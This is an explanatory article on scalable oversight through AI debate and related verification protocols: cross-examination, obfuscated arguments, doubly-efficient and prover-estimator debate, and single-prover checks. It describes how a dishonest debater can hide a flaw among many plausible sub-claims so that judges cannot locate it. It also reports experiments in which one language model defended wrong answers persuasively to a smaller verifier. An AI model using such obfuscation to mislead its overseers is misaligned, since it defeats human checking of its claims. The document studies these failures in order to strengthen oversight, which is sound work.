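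Nobody can save a copy of a person, so when an opponent's answer came as a surprise, the human debaters instead went back to the original statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith. Barnes and colleagues also suggested bringing in a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the halving game, Alice has to state everything in the computer's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can give only a summary, which fits many possible memory contents. Some may make the first half of the run correct and others the second half, even if none makes both correct, so Bob has no particular half to attack.

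With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate what was in any given memory cell after any given step. If the computation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps and 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells, a full record would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, but Bob needs only 200 bits to specify the step and cell he is asking about. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone, so its answers cannot depend on which half Bob has attacked. Together, its answers amount to a complete record that nobody has to write down.

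If Alice's result is false, this record must break the rules of the computation somewhere. Bob is a copy of the same model and can predict her answers, so he repeatedly halves the part of the run he is searching until he reaches the broken step, and the judge checks the few entries involved. If Alice changes an entry at this point, Bob shows the judge what her earlier copy said. Having the copy answer at random doesn't help her either, because ten random yes-or-no answers all agree only about once in 500 attempts.

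Alice's copy can answer questions about any part of an exponentially long proof, the kind that problems in NEXP have, while the judge reads only a few entries. Ordinary debate stays within PSPACE because every possible debate can be tried separately. That method fails here because the copy's answers have to stay the same across debates. The 2020 post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* places amplification and recursive reward modelling between PSPACE and NEXP, in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

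Barnes and colleagues suspect that no stable strategy exists for debaters trained with cross-examination, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. The theoretical result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, since Bob must find one broken step in a record with 2²⁰⁰ entries.

### A mistake that nobody can locate

Barnes ran into this limit while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but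 could not find the flaw. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but only by weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to avoid.

Cross-examination doesn't help here. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the mistake is either, so her copies give the same answers she does.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that a few flawed steps are responsible, but the argument is too large to search and neither knows where the flaws are. Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. The new finding was that people debating in ordinary language could often construct such arguments, and that these were hard to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, such arguments are possible for every physics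 question they had been studying.

They also explain how to construct one. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. So the second claim is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can split each claim again using another statement with an even chance of being true, which gives four claims with one false. After ten rounds, the debater has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

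In a physics debate, each sub-claim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say and give real support to the answer. After enough sub-claims, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has made so many plausible but false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

### Claiming that a composite number is prime

A computer can quickly show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, a test of this kind takes about 2,000 squarings, while finding the factors is extremely hard.

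Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range from 2 to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. If all 1,000 claims were true, the number would be prime. But one interval contains the smaller of the two prime factors, so one claim is false.

Bob knows from his test that Alice is wrong, but he has to say which interval contains the factor. If he could always do this, he could divide that interval into 1,000 smaller ones, find the right one again and keep going. Each round would give him about three more digits of a 309-digit factor, so he would have the whole factor after about 103 rounds. Finding the false interval every time is therefore as hard as factoring the number. Alice only has to write "no factor" 1,000 times to put Bob in this position. The 2024 post *Debate,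 Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a similar example to show how little work this takes her.

Bob can give a proof that his test works, but Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate. Each debater is now making the same complaint about the other's argument. If the judge asks for more detail, the debate reaches a statement that one side says is correct and the other says is very probably correct.

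Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look different. Bob could point out that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her. The judge could also check the whole proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart in this way.

### Ten checks of a thousand parts

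Suppose a judge faces an argument with 1,000 parts, all of which must hold, and has time to check ten at random. If the argument is sound, all ten checks pass. If one part is false, the judge misses it with probability

1 − 10/1,000 = 99%.

If a judge began by thinking that the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one false part, ten successful checks would lower the chance of a false part only from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent (0.99/1.99). The judge would need 500 checks for an even chance of finding the false part, if there is one, and 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

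The judge's own mistakes make this harder. If the judge wrongly rejects one true part in a hundred, ten checks will produce a false alarm in nearly 10 per cent of sound arguments. If just one of an argument's 1,000 parts is false, ten checks will include it only 1 per cent of the time. Spot checks work better when the aggregator allows for some false parts. If at least 100 of the 1,000 parts must be false before the conclusion fails, ten checks find a false part in about 65 per cent of false arguments.

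Debate was supposed to improve on random checks by letting Bob choose what the judge looks at. Barnes and colleagues use a counting example to show how this advantage can disappear. The debaters know the correct total for a large range and can count small ranges exactly, but they can only estimate the counts for ranges in between. Suppose Alice's total is 8 too high. She can spread the error so that each half is 4 too high, each quarter 2 and each eighth 1. At each further split, the extra 1 has to go into one half or the other, and Bob can only guess which. If it takes ten more splits to reach a range small enough to count exactly, he ends up at a false count in about one in 1,024 debates.

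### Why the judge cannot just reject doubtful arguments

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, an argument stands if nobody can show a flaw in it, which gives up soundness because obfuscated arguments get through. The judge could instead reject any argument unless someone can rule out flaws in it, but this would give up completeness because it would also reject many true claims. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument with 1,000 steps could win by saying that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. The judge would have some reason to agree, since a person who is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only about 37 per cent sure that all of them hold.

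Honest arguments in the physics debates also grew long. Barnes and Christiano's partial tree for one correct answer had about 30 claims, with less than half of it expanded. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96 per cent likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

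It might help if obfuscated arguments had some recognisable feature. One possibility is that they don't reflect how anyone reached the answer, but this is often true of honest arguments too, because an expert who relies on tacit knowledge has to construct a separate, much longer argument for the judge.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano call this the obvious next step, but they worry that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. An expert may feel that one approach to a problem will be messier than another simply from having solved many similar problems. In her interview with Filan, Barnes says that she might get such a feeling about an argument in mechanics but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

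### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can still split a question in a way that hides the error. Barnes and Christiano say this happens when the split includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks the model whether each of the 1,000 intervals contains a factor. The model cannot find factors this large, so it answers "no factor" every time. It is right 999 times out of 1,000, but the combined answer is wrong. If the person then trains a new model on that answer, the new model learns the mistake.

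A person who checked ten of the model's answers would probably find them all correct, as a debate judge would. Barnes and Christiano say that people can't always tell a tree with a bad split and a wrong answer from one with a good split and a right answer without going through the whole tree. One reader thought existing methods for making models robust might help, but wasn't sure how.

The same problem can affect recursive reward modelling when the helpers cannot find a flaw. If the hospital plan described earlier fails because of a combination of details that the helper cannot identify, the helper may name something harmless, and the user passes the plan. The helper could instead warn that a plan of this size probably has a serious flaw somewhere, but the same warning would apply equally to many good plans. Like the debate judge, the user must then either pass some bad plans or reject many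 good ones. The agent that writes the plans doesn't need to intend this, because training can concentrate its errors where the helper misses them, as it does with human reviewers.

### How serious is the problem?

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything a model knows if a person could follow each step of some argument for it, however long. They now think this was too optimistic, and that obfuscated arguments may be an important limitation for both debate and amplification. In their view, judges can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it takes many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument.

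Barnes and Christiano say that debate can verify only problems in MA if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that the judge may also make random choices when checking the proof. A reader suggested that each debater write out its full argument in advance, so that the opponent can quote any unsupported passage. Barnes and Christiano replied that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, though it is close to how they expect to run debates in practice. If a developer has the resources to check every step this way, a model trained to imitate the judge could read both arguments and look for mistakes, without a complicated debate.

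The evidence that the problem is common is fairly weak. Barnes told Filan that the group had not robustly shown by experiment that people can construct such arguments. They had come up with some, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at constructing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes still thinks the problem makes debate "significantly less powerful" than the group had hoped.

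In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader thinks that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in particular circumstances, which researchers could learn to identify. A dishonest debater has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves, which happens to be easy with factors. A co-author replies that weaker versions are probably common. For example, if the task is to find the best flight, Alice may offer the best one she has found, knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more time to search. With factoring, a little more time doesn't help, because Bob has nothing to show until he finds a factor.

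The post also considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to answer. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims to know it and gets it wrong. But a reader pointed out that Alice could say "I don't know". That would count against her only if Bob could show that his question was about as hard as hers, and the post offers no precise way to make that comparison. For some problems, Bob cannot create a suitable question whose answer he knows.

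Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the problem an area of active research and notes that an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. A newer protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this if small errors in the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion.

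## What can be verified when the provers' computing power is limited?

The PSPACE theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. When both have limits, the same rules can favour the liar, because Alice can quickly write an obfuscated argument whose flaw would take Bob centuries to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater must be able to win with little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work than the task takes. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. Computer scientists first used the term for methods that let a customer quickly check a computation done by an untrusted server.

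To measure the work, suppose a very patient person could settle the claim by following fixed instructions for *T* steps, some of them mechanical and others requiring a human judgement, such as whether one clause of a contract contradicts another. The honest debater's work should be close to *T* steps. The number of human judgements the judge needs should ideally stay the same however large *T* is.

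### One debater writes, the other points

The debate works like the circuit debate described earlier, with steps of the instructions in place of gates. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob follows the same instructions and names a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step against the earlier results it relies on.

In the pull request example, the instructions might be to trace what the code does, function by function, and cite the documentation for every library call. Suppose Alice's argument has 50,000 steps, and step 31,207 is the claim that a library call returns its results in sorted order. That step relies on step 12, which gives the library's version number, and step 31,206, which quotes the documentation. If the documentation doesn't specify an order, Bob names step 31,207, and the judge reads three steps out of 50,000. If the production environment runs a different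 version, the mistake is in step 12, and Bob has to name that step instead.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can find a wrong step at the first place where her record differs from his, because everything before that point is correct. As long as the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins every time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for debates with cross-examination, whose rules also let the judge look up parts of the record without reading the rest. They prove a similar theorem for the halving game, which needs no cross-examination. The table shows how the required resources grow, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the memory the instructions require, ℓ is the length of one question to the human judge, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the judge's answers.

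| Debate | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Full record | *T* log *T* | ℓ log *T* | constant |
| Full record, judge's answers vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + ℓ log *T* | *K*² |

The full record helps most when a task needs a lot of memory. If a run of 1,048,576 steps uses a million bits of memory, the judge in the halving game reads about 20 snapshots of it, or 20 million bits. With a full record, the judge reads one step and a few 20-bit numbers showing where to look.

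These theorems also cover solutions that Alice has to come up with herself, such as the code in the pull request. The instructions then describe how to check the solution, and the stated amount of work includes arguing for the solution but not finding it.

### Why Bob can find the flaw, and what it costs

Alice's obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime consisted of 1,000 claims, each that a particular interval contained no factor. A person cannot check such a claim in one step. The obvious instructions for checking the claims would be to try every possible divisor, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ of them below the number's square root. Alice can't write a record of that many divisions, so she can't use the argument. Bob's test showing that the number is composite is short enough for a computer to write out digit by digit.

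Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice either, because her record still has only *T* steps, and Bob can go through all of them in about the time it takes to carry out the instructions.

However, recursion no longer saves the debaters work. In a tree of width 10 and depth 6, debaters who follow one path state only 60 sub-claims. With a full record, Alice has to write out all 1,111,110, and Bob has to check them. Suppose the pull request contains 2,000 functions and Alice claims that no two of them interfere. In a recursive debate, she can state this in one line and then defend only the pair that Bob picks. With a full record, unless there is a shorter argument, she has to write a step for each of the 1,999,000 pairs, even though the judge still looks at only one step.

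The larger limitation is that some true claims have no such record, for instance when they rest on tacit knowledge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful systems may carry out feasible computations that have no human-checkable record of feasible length. They leave open whether a debate could cover such computations and still give the honest side an efficient way to win.

The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately. In the pull request debate, Alice and Bob must know what the judge would say at any of the 50,000 steps, though the judge answers at only one. If Bob misjudges what the judge would accept, he may object to a sound step and miss the real error. Another open question in the paper is whether approximate predictions would be enough.

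### A judge whose answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each judgement as random and independent of the others, with a fixed chance of "yes" for each question. A claim counts as true if following the instructions ends in "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and false if it does so at most a third of the time.

The example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice says there is a three-in-four chance that a rater would call a particular study flawed. The study must still be recorded as either flawed or not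 flawed in this run. If Alice could choose which, she could leave out every study that hurts her case, and each choice would look plausible. Noisy simulations caused the same problem in the halving game.

To prevent this, a copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's choice. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The result is random even if only one of them picks randomly. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks 0.75 is wrong. The judge then asks many raters about that study, and Alice loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from 0.75. If Bob never objects, the last step of the record gives the verdict.

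Alice could still misstate every probability by slightly less than the judge can detect, and over thousands of steps these errors might change the result. The theorem rules this out with a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how quickly an output can change when its inputs change. Let *M* be the instructions, *O* the actual judge and *O*′ any other judge. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every question *x*,

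|P[*M* says yes to *x* with *O*] − P[*M* says yes to *x* with *O*′]| < *K* · max |P[*O* says yes to *z*] − P[*O*′ says yes to *z*]|

where the maximum is over all the small questions *z* that a judge might face. With *K* = 2, for example, changing the chance of "yes" by up to one percentage point on every small question changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than two points.

The aggregator strongly affects *K*. If it returns one of 1,000 judgements at random, *K* is about 1. If a final "yes" requires at least 501 of 1,001 judgements to be "yes", and each has a 70 per cent chance of being "yes", *K* is between 4 and 5. If a final "yes" requires all of 1,000 judgements to be "yes", and raters always say "yes", *K* is about 1,000, because a 0.01 per cent chance of "no" on each judgement would lower the chance of a final "yes" by nearly 10 per cent.

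The paper gives the number of samples the judge needs to settle a disputed step as

*r* = 192*d*² ln 100, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up.

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. The judge would have to put the question about one caffeine study to raters nearly 20 million times, because it has to detect very small errors. Alice's 75 per cent passes only if the raters' share is within 1/600 of it, between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent. The number of repetitions grows with the square of *K*, to about 500 million for *K* = 5 and 20 trillion for *K* = 1,000. The theorem reduces the number of human judgements only if *K* is small compared with the square root of *T*.

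These constants are far from the smallest possible. With *d* = 10, the same proof works for *K* = 1 and needs about 88,000 samples. But it then guarantees only that the judge accepts true claims at least 54 per cent of the time and false ones at most 49 per cent, compared with 60 and 40 per cent in the theorem. At the theorem's rates, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt.

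The raters still define what is correct, as the oracle did in the earlier models. If three quarters of them mistake a sound statistical method for a flaw, an honest Alice therefore has to report 75 per cent. The paper leaves open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions.

### Proofs without an opponent

Debate needs two AI systems with similar abilities and an incentive to argue, at least one of which must be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, think this may be unrealistic and look for ways to verify a claim from a single untrusted prover. As noted earlier, the classical methods fail when the computation queries a black box such as human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that no method can work for every such computation. For example, if the result depends on each of a million unpredictable answers, the judge has to check all of them.

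Chen and colleagues get around this by assuming that the result doesn't depend on every answer. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are changed. A changed answer may affect which questions come later, but the usual answers to those questions don't count as changes.

In their simplest protocol for such computations, the prover carries out the computation and lists every question it put to the human-judgement oracle, with the answer. The prover then sends the judge a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that makes it infeasible to alter the list later. With the answers listed, the rest of the computation involves no black box, so the prover can use a classical method to show that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers. The judge doesn't have to read the list.

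The judge still has to check the answers, so it picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to a person and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the list. If ε is 1 per cent, the judge checks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the chance of missing every error is at most 13 per cent with 200 checks and less than 1 per cent with 500. If no more than 1 per cent are wrong, the result is still correct.

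The fingerprint works only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited prover could find two lists with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give proofs that hold against unlimited provers, but these take many more rounds. In these proofs, the judge also asks more questions when some questions in the computation depend on earlier answers. With ten layers of such questions, the judge must ask roughly ten times as many.

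### Could human judgement meet the condition?

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few different answers could reverse would not mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind doesn't help when every part must hold. Suppose a claim has 1,000 parts and three people judge each one, with the majority deciding. The list has 3,000 answers, but two wrong answers about the same part can reverse the conclusion. So ε can be at most 1/3,000, and the judge would have to make 6,000 checks, twice the number of answers on the list. With 101 people per part, it takes 51 wrong answers to reverse the conclusion, but the list has 101,000 answers and the judge needs about 4,000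 checks. Both totals exceed the 1,000 questions it would take to ask one person about each part.

The pull request has the same problem if one bad function can break the program. Random checks will probably miss the function, but Bob can point to it if Alice has written everything out. A claim that needs only a majority is a better fit. If 600 of 1,000 studies support the claim, about 100 would have to be misjudged to change the conclusion, so ε is close to 10 per cent and about 20 checks are enough. But the definition requires this margin for every question the computation might face, so a computation that must also decide cases of 501 to 499 is not robust. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which realistic tasks meet the condition and to define redundancy precisely.

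They also have a protocol for fragile computations, but it requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover fixes two polynomials, *G* for the questions and *F* for the answers, so that *G*(7) encodes the seventh question and *F*(7) its answer. The judge picks a random point *u* and uses a single query to check that *F*(*u*) matches the oracle's answer to *G*(*u*). Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so if even one answer is wrong, the check fails for almost every *u*. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false *F* could match the oracle at no more than 100 million points, so a judge choosing from 2¹²⁸ points would almost always catch the error.

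Human judgement is unlikely to meet this condition, because the random point hardly ever corresponds to a real question, so a person would have nothing to read. A database can meet it, because a standard method extends any table of zeros and ones to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the judge trusts must then compute the polynomial's value at the random point, which may require going through the whole database.

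In both cases, the judge also needs a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do. They have not tried any of their protocols in practice.

### When a person does the checking

In the protocols described so far, an algorithm runs the checks and people only answer single questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who questions one language model and may make mistakes while checking what it says.

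In their example, a model draws up a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements: one for each session's availability, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, covering shared speakers and shared rooms. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a 1 per cent chance of landing on it, however the model answers.

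The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the organiser does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers as it goes. If the claim is false, the score does not grow on average, so when δ is 0.05, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

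The guarantee for true claims is weaker. If *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model answers adequately, a true claim that needs *n* checks is accepted with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ, if there is time for all of them. In the schedule example, if δ is 5 per cent and *c* is 90 per cent, *q̄* is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passes. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is 0.9³³², which is less than one in a quadrillion. If the organiser does 99.9 per cent of checks correctly, 299 passes are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 74 per cent. That organiser would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once, which would catch a conflict at least 99.9 per cent of the time and pass a good schedule at least 90 per cent of the time.

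The organiser may also check entries that look suspicious, but nobody knows how likely these checks are to expose an error, so they add nothing to the guarantee. If only one check in five is random and the organiser doesn't keep track of which ones, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663.

Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the claim. To check that two matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*, a person can choose a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*. If *C* is wrong in even one place, the results differ at least half the time. Using assumed figures for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time. They calculate an error bound of 6.2 per cent for multiplying the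 matrices directly, which is above their 5 per cent target, but this bound falls to 3.4 per cent if they assume the direct multiplication is half as demanding.

Each application has to justify its own values of *q* and *c*. Justifying *c* is especially hard because it must hold throughout the review, even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. An average success rate from a study of reviewers would not establish this. The claim must also be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review, so a revised schedule needs a new review.

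Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the random checks or the score, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these simulations. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198 deliberately wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended on difficult science questions. It accepted 18 when Sonnet also had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. On multiple-choice questions from the harder test Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25 per cent of its right ones.

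## Can a debater win by estimating where errors lie?

In the debates described so far, Bob has to point to the false part of Alice's argument, so he loses if neither of them can find it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, she can't do this, and Bob wins.

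Code reviewers already do something similar. They often can't find a bug by reading, but can tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though even its author may not know where. Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that it works, and Alice has no good reason to call any of those probabilities too low.

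### Betting against Bob's estimates

Alice first answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks a "yes" is. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

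After *d* splits, the judge answers the remaining claim directly.

The first step is a bet at odds that Bob has set. Suppose he gave the claim 36 per cent, Alice says this is too low, and his estimates for the sub-claims then imply 60 per cent. A random draw from those estimates decides whether the claim counts as true for this bet. If it does, Alice gains 0.64 of the stake, and otherwise she loses 0.36 of it. On average she gains

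0.6 × 0.64 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

of the stake, which is the gap between Bob's two figures. If she says "too high", gains and losses change places, and if she says "about right", nobody pays. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. Alice also gets an opening reward if a draw at Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Bob can therefore lose either because his estimates contradict one another or because they agree with one another but not with the judge.

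### One false part among a thousand

The simplest obfuscated argument has *q* parts that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which, as with the intervals in the argument that RSA-2048 is prime. With 1,000 parts, Bob had a 1/1,000 chance of picking the false one under the older rules. Now he can say that each part has a 1/1,000 chance of being false and that exactly one is false.

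If Bob treated the parts as independent, his estimates would imply a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 are true. But he says that exactly one is false, so the chance is zero. This agrees with his estimate for the whole claim, which he knows to be false.

Alice picks a part and says that 99.9 per cent is too low. She is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 of the stake each time, but loses 0.999 of it the other time. Her average gain is

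0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives zero, as does any other value of *q*. If she splits the part again into 1,000 equally obscure parts, Bob assigns each a one-in-a-million probability of being false, and she still can't gain. She has also missed the opening reward, because Bob assigned her answer zero probability.

This works only if Alice knows no more than Bob. If she multiplied the two primes herself, she knows which interval contains a factor. She can pick that interval, say that 99.9 per cent is too high, and gain 0.999 of the stake by exposing the flaw in her own argument. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters must have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar Bob who can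 see her thoughts or her context. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

### How much can small errors change the conclusion?

Bob may also lie about a true claim. He could try to spread the lie so thinly over the sub-claims that no single estimate looks wrong. Whether he can do this depends on the aggregator, and stability measures the extent to which it is possible.

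A split is ρ-stable if the following holds for every δ. When each sub-claim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ. In symbols, with *z*\* for the correct answers to the sub-claims, *z* for answers that may contain errors and *M* for the aggregator,

P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*z*\*)] ≤ ρ · maxᵢ P[*z*ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ\*].

This has to hold however the errors are connected, even if they always occur together.

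Suppose a claim is true if most of 600 studies support it, and 400 do. At least 100 of the 400 must be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, at most 20 are wrong on average. The chance that 100 or more are wrong is then at most 20/100, or 20 per cent, since otherwise the average would exceed 20. The conclusion's chance of error is therefore at most four times the 5 per cent limit for each study, and ρ is 4.

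A lower value would be wrong, because the errors could occur together. Suppose that one time in five, a random 100 of the 400 studies are wrong, and otherwise none are. Each study is then wrong 5 per cent of the time (a fifth of a quarter), but the conclusion is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

The number of studies makes no difference. If a share *s* of them supports the claim, the conclusion fails once a share *s* − ½ is wrong, so

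ρ = *s* / (*s* − ½).

For support from two thirds, this is (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. Unanimous support gives 2, support from 60 per cent gives 6, and support from 51 per cent gives 51. If all *q* parts must hold, ρ is *q*, because the errors can be arranged so that exactly one part is wrong at a time. Fractional block sensitivity is an equivalent measure in query complexity.

### Why the stakes grow by a factor of ρ

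Suppose that Alice defends a true claim with ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, and that Bob gives the claim a 36 per cent chance of being true, which is 64 percentage points too low. To stay consistent, his estimates for the sub-claims must imply the same 36 per cent. Stability then requires at least one of them to be off by 16 points. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks that one. Bob needs an error of only 4 points at the next level, and 1 point when the debate reaches the judge.

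A lie can thus shrink by a factor of ρ at each level, so the protocol multiplies the stake by ρ each time to compensate. In the table, the first stake is 1 point and Bob's errors are in percentage points. Bob either stays consistent to the end or backs down after the first split by giving estimates that imply 60 per cent.

| Bet | Stake | Error if consistent | Alice's gain | Error if he backs down | Alice's gain |
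|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0.24 |
| Second | 4 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 16 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Judge's answer | 64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.40 |

Alice gains 0.64 either way. If the opening reward is also 1 point, she expects 0.36 from it, which brings her total to 1. If the stakes only doubled, the stake on the judge's bet would be 8, and she would gain just 0.08 from a consistent Bob.

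The same holds for any strategy Bob chooses. Let *e*₀ be his error on the original claim and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on his errors on the sub-claims that Alice picks. A bet with stake ρʲ earns her at least ρʲ(*e*ⱼ − ρ*e*ⱼ₊₁) on average, because the sub-claims can account for an error of at most ρ*e*ⱼ₊₁. The last bet earns ρᵈ*e*_d. These amounts add up to *e*₀, because all the other terms cancel. Alice may lose some early bets, but later ones make up for the losses, so Bob does no better by lying than he would have by telling the truth.

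Brown-Cohen and colleagues write the same rule in reverse, with a last stake of 1 and each earlier stake smaller by a factor of ρ, which makes the drawback of deep debates easier to see. With ρ = 4 and six levels, the first stake is only 1/4,096 of the last, so random gains and losses on the later bets can easily outweigh the reward for a correct opening answer.

### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness applies when Alice knows at least one stable way to split the claim at every level and can answer every sub-claim correctly. She then earns at least a fixed average reward by telling the truth, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.

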